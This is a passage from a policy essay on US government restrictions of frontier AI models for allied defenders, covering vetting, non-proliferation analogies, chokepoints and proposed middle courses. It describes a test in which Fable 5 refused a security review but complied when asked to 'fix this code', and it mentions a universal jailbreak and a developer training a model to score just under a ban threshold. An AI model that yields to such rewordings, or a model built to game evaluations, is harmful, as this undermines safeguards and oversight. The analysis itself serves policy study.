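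The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that people can hide their location with a VPN, and that an American can forward a model's answers to a foreigner. The government therefore can't vet the general public quickly, and this applies to Americans as much as to Canadians. Named institutions are easier to vet. Lutnick cleared more than 100 American ones within two weeks of his order, and officials had earlier approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas. The case of the South Korean telecoms company shows that vetting can go wrong, but also that a developer can remove one member without disconnecting the others.

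The premise about patching is the strongest. Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the June shutdown, according to Cody. Somebody has to write a fix for each one, and users have to install it. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, an extra month for patching matters a lot.

But a delay helps only if defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. Withholding the model from the general public gives them that time. Extending the restriction to a Danish power company gives American software makers no more time, except in the unlikely case that the company would leak its access, and it prevents the company from checking its own software with the model. The argument for delay therefore supports giving a model to defenders first, whichever allied country they are in.

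Washington may also have a reason it would be less willing to discuss. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers through unfixed flaws, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. If allies search the same software with the same model, they will fix some flaws that the agency would rather leave unfixed. No official appears to have given this as a reason for the restrictions. American companies' searches also lead to such fixes, but preventing allies from making more of them would still benefit the United States.

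### The non-proliferation argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They want governments to keep AI's most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs. Developers would guard their weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The three think that even the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither wants terrorists to have such abilities.

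This is a good argument for protecting weights and for checking who gets a model without safeguards. Unless British or Japanese cyber agencies are likely to leak, it is a much weaker argument for withholding models from them, because they are not rogue actors.

Nuclear controls also came with a bargain, which allies were not offered in June. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version could give Denmark dependable access to defensive models if it met agreed security rules. Belfield has proposed an "NPT for AI" in which participating states could deny chips to "compute havens", countries where developers could escape the rules. A country facing that threat would at least know what it had to do to get the chips.

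The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on defence. Unlike a warhead, which can't protect a bank from other warheads, Mythos can help the bank find the security flaws that another model would exploit.

### What restriction costs the United States

Withholding technology most immediately hurts defenders. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, describes the test behind the June order. Researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added others, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did.

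Security teams make that request every day, so a filter that blocks it hinders their work. A similar problem arose in 2013, when the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software". Their wording was so broad that it covered the tools companies use to test their own defences. Cody recounts that security researchers objected and the Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule.

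Withholding a model from allied defenders while American ones keep it does not always hurt the United States in the short run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on what each side can afford and organise. A rich American bank with Mythos could become safer while a Danish hospital without it falls further behind. But the two countries run much of the same software, and American companies have offices, suppliers and customers in Denmark. An attacker who breaks into a supplier's network in Copenhagen may be able to reach its customer's network in Chicago.

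Washington also loses information about its own models. Before Fable 5's launch, Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind. Suppose one testing team catches 70 percent of serious faults. Adding an equally good team whose misses are unrelated to the first team's would raise the total to 91 percent. Real teams miss some of the same faults, so the gain would be smaller. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign testers weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. It adds that stopping a model just before release doesn't slow frontier development, because the developer has already built the model and can carry on with the next one.

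Withholding technology also loses customers, a harm that takes longer to appear. Reinsch warns that strict controls reduce the revenue American companies need for their next products, and encourage buyers and foreign governments to develop alternatives. He says this has happened before with technologies including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. After Congress tightened the export rules for satellites in the late 1990s, a European manufacturer began to sell satellites without the American parts that the rules covered, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

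R Street calls the June order "an effective advertisement" for AI made elsewhere. So far there is little public evidence that foreign customers have left American developers in large numbers. Some of the first customers to switch went from one American company to another, because OpenAI's models stayed on sale while Anthropic's were unavailable. A second or third ban would probably have more effect, because companies need time to test and adopt a new supplier.

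Reinsch is just as critical of people who want to sell American technology to everyone, because some of it would inevitably reach China and Russia. He doubts that better safeguards will ever fix the problem for good. He would prefer that the United States stay ahead by "running faster". That is sensible advice for the United States, but it doesn't settle who should get the models. An ally also loses more in a cutoff when American developers are further ahead.

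Finally, allies spend money duplicating technology that already exists. The Americans who complained about Galileo thought Europe should have spent the money on military equipment, and the same complaint applies to much of today's spending on national AI models. Duplication can have some value, as the British warhead designs showed in 1958. But Britain took a decade to produce something the Americans wanted to see, and most national AI programmes are much further behind than Britain was.

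### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a theory of why a state would accept such costs. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

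One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. American officials have used its records to trace terrorists' money, and the United States and Europe pressed it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI and describe the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. Marta Granados Hernández, also of CEPA, sees why officials might want a new chokepoint. Chip controls have disappointed them because China found other ways to get computing power and allies were difficult to work with.

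The panopticon effect, a state's ability to gather intelligence from networks under its jurisdiction, gives Washington a reason to let foreigners keep using American models. Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its servers, and it has since promised to tell the government about malicious activity. A ban that moves foreign users onto open-weight models therefore deprives the United States of some of this intelligence.

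Woodward and Rogoyski think that coercion "invites exit" and that repeated coercion speeds it up, though Iran's case suggests that the targets can find it very hard to leave. When the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX to keep some trade going. It completed a single transaction, and its owners closed it in 2023. European companies avoided it because they cared more about the American market than about Iran.

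A hosted model is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one respect, because a customer can switch to another without persuading others to follow. Banks need SWIFT because other banks use it, but a Danish bank gets the same help from Claude whether or not anyone else uses it. The bank can switch if it can accept a model that is some months behind. If it needs the best model available, its only alternatives are from other American companies.

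### Was the June order coercion?

Many Europeans thought so. French politicians from the far right to the far left condemned the order. One MP called it a "kill switch", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing leader, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

Christakis had criticised the order too, but thinks they misread it. He argues that the June order was an attempt to enforce AI safety with the wrong law. Officials wanted the model offline for everybody, he says, and used a rule about foreigners because they had no other legal tool that would work at once. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act helps the government get companies to produce things, not to take them off the market. No American agency can recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a dangerous medicine.

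That explanation is convincing for the night of 12 June, because coercion normally comes with a demand and Washington asked nothing of Paris or London. It fits later events less well. On 26 June American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 while allied ones waited, and in September the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Those decisions deliberately put Americans first, though they still don't look like attempts to extract something from allies.

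For an ally deciding how much to spend on alternatives, the motive for a shutdown matters less than whether it could happen again. Europe built Galileo to guard against a GPS shutdown that Lewis thought would never come, whereas the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has already happened once.

### Middle courses

In June, officials went within hours from an informal request to a worldwide licence requirement. Several writers have proposed something in between.

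In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers. The agency would choose remedies in proportion to the danger and work towards mutual recognition with allies. Rasser answers the possible objection that industry would capture the agency by arguing that the present system is already open to capture, because one company's unverified claim led the government to act against another company's product.

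Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to publish their criteria for restricting a model and to pass laws on which uses need state control. They also want developers to maintain access for allied countries' national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams when everyone else loses it. Shaun Ee and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under their proposal, developers would promote wide access to some cyber abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while still considering trusted defenders.

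| Proposal | What it could have changed in June | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated measures | Anthropic limits Fable 5's work on code first and shuts the model down only if that fails | A workaround as ordinary as "fix this code" is hard to block narrowly |
| Priority access for defenders | Named allied agencies, banks and power companies keep Mythos 5 | Somebody has to vet them, and one bad choice could discredit the list |
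| A review agency | Officials test Amazon's claim before they act | Congress has to pass a law, and developers pay skilled testers far more than the government does |
| Published criteria | Developers and allies know beforehand what could lead to a ban | A developer could train a model to score just below the threshold |
| Joint development with allies, as Belfield proposes | Allies have a share in the model and a say in who uses it | More people handle the weights, and Washington doesn't need the money |

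Officials might have begun a graduated response by phoning Anthropic to say exactly what Amazon had found. Anthropic's classifiers already sent suspicious requests to an older model, so the company could have made them much stricter that evening. If people still got past them, it could have switched off all of Fable 5's programming help for accounts it had not vetted. That would have annoyed many customers, but they could still have used the model to translate or summarise documents. Mythos 5 could have stayed on throughout, because the reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to get round.

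Priority access for defenders would be the quickest of the five to introduce, since Glasswing and Lutnick's list of American institutions already work in roughly this way. It also answers most of the case for restriction, because it keeps a dangerous model from the public while defenders use it. But Washington could remove an ally from the list at any time. Granados Hernández expects this risk to make allies scramble for places on a "trusted" list and keep looking for alternatives.

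GPS offers a partial answer. When Clinton stopped blurring the signal, he kept the ability to deny it in a particular region if national security was at stake, so the government could respond to a local threat without degrading the service everywhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the blurring feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. That made it harder for a later president to resume blurring.

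The nearest equivalent for AI would be to store a model's weights in a secure data centre in an allied country, where that country's cyber agency could use them during a cutoff. Washington would find it much harder to switch off that copy. The developer would have to accept a somewhat greater risk of theft, so the arrangement would suit a few allies with very good security, and probably only models that are no longer the newest.
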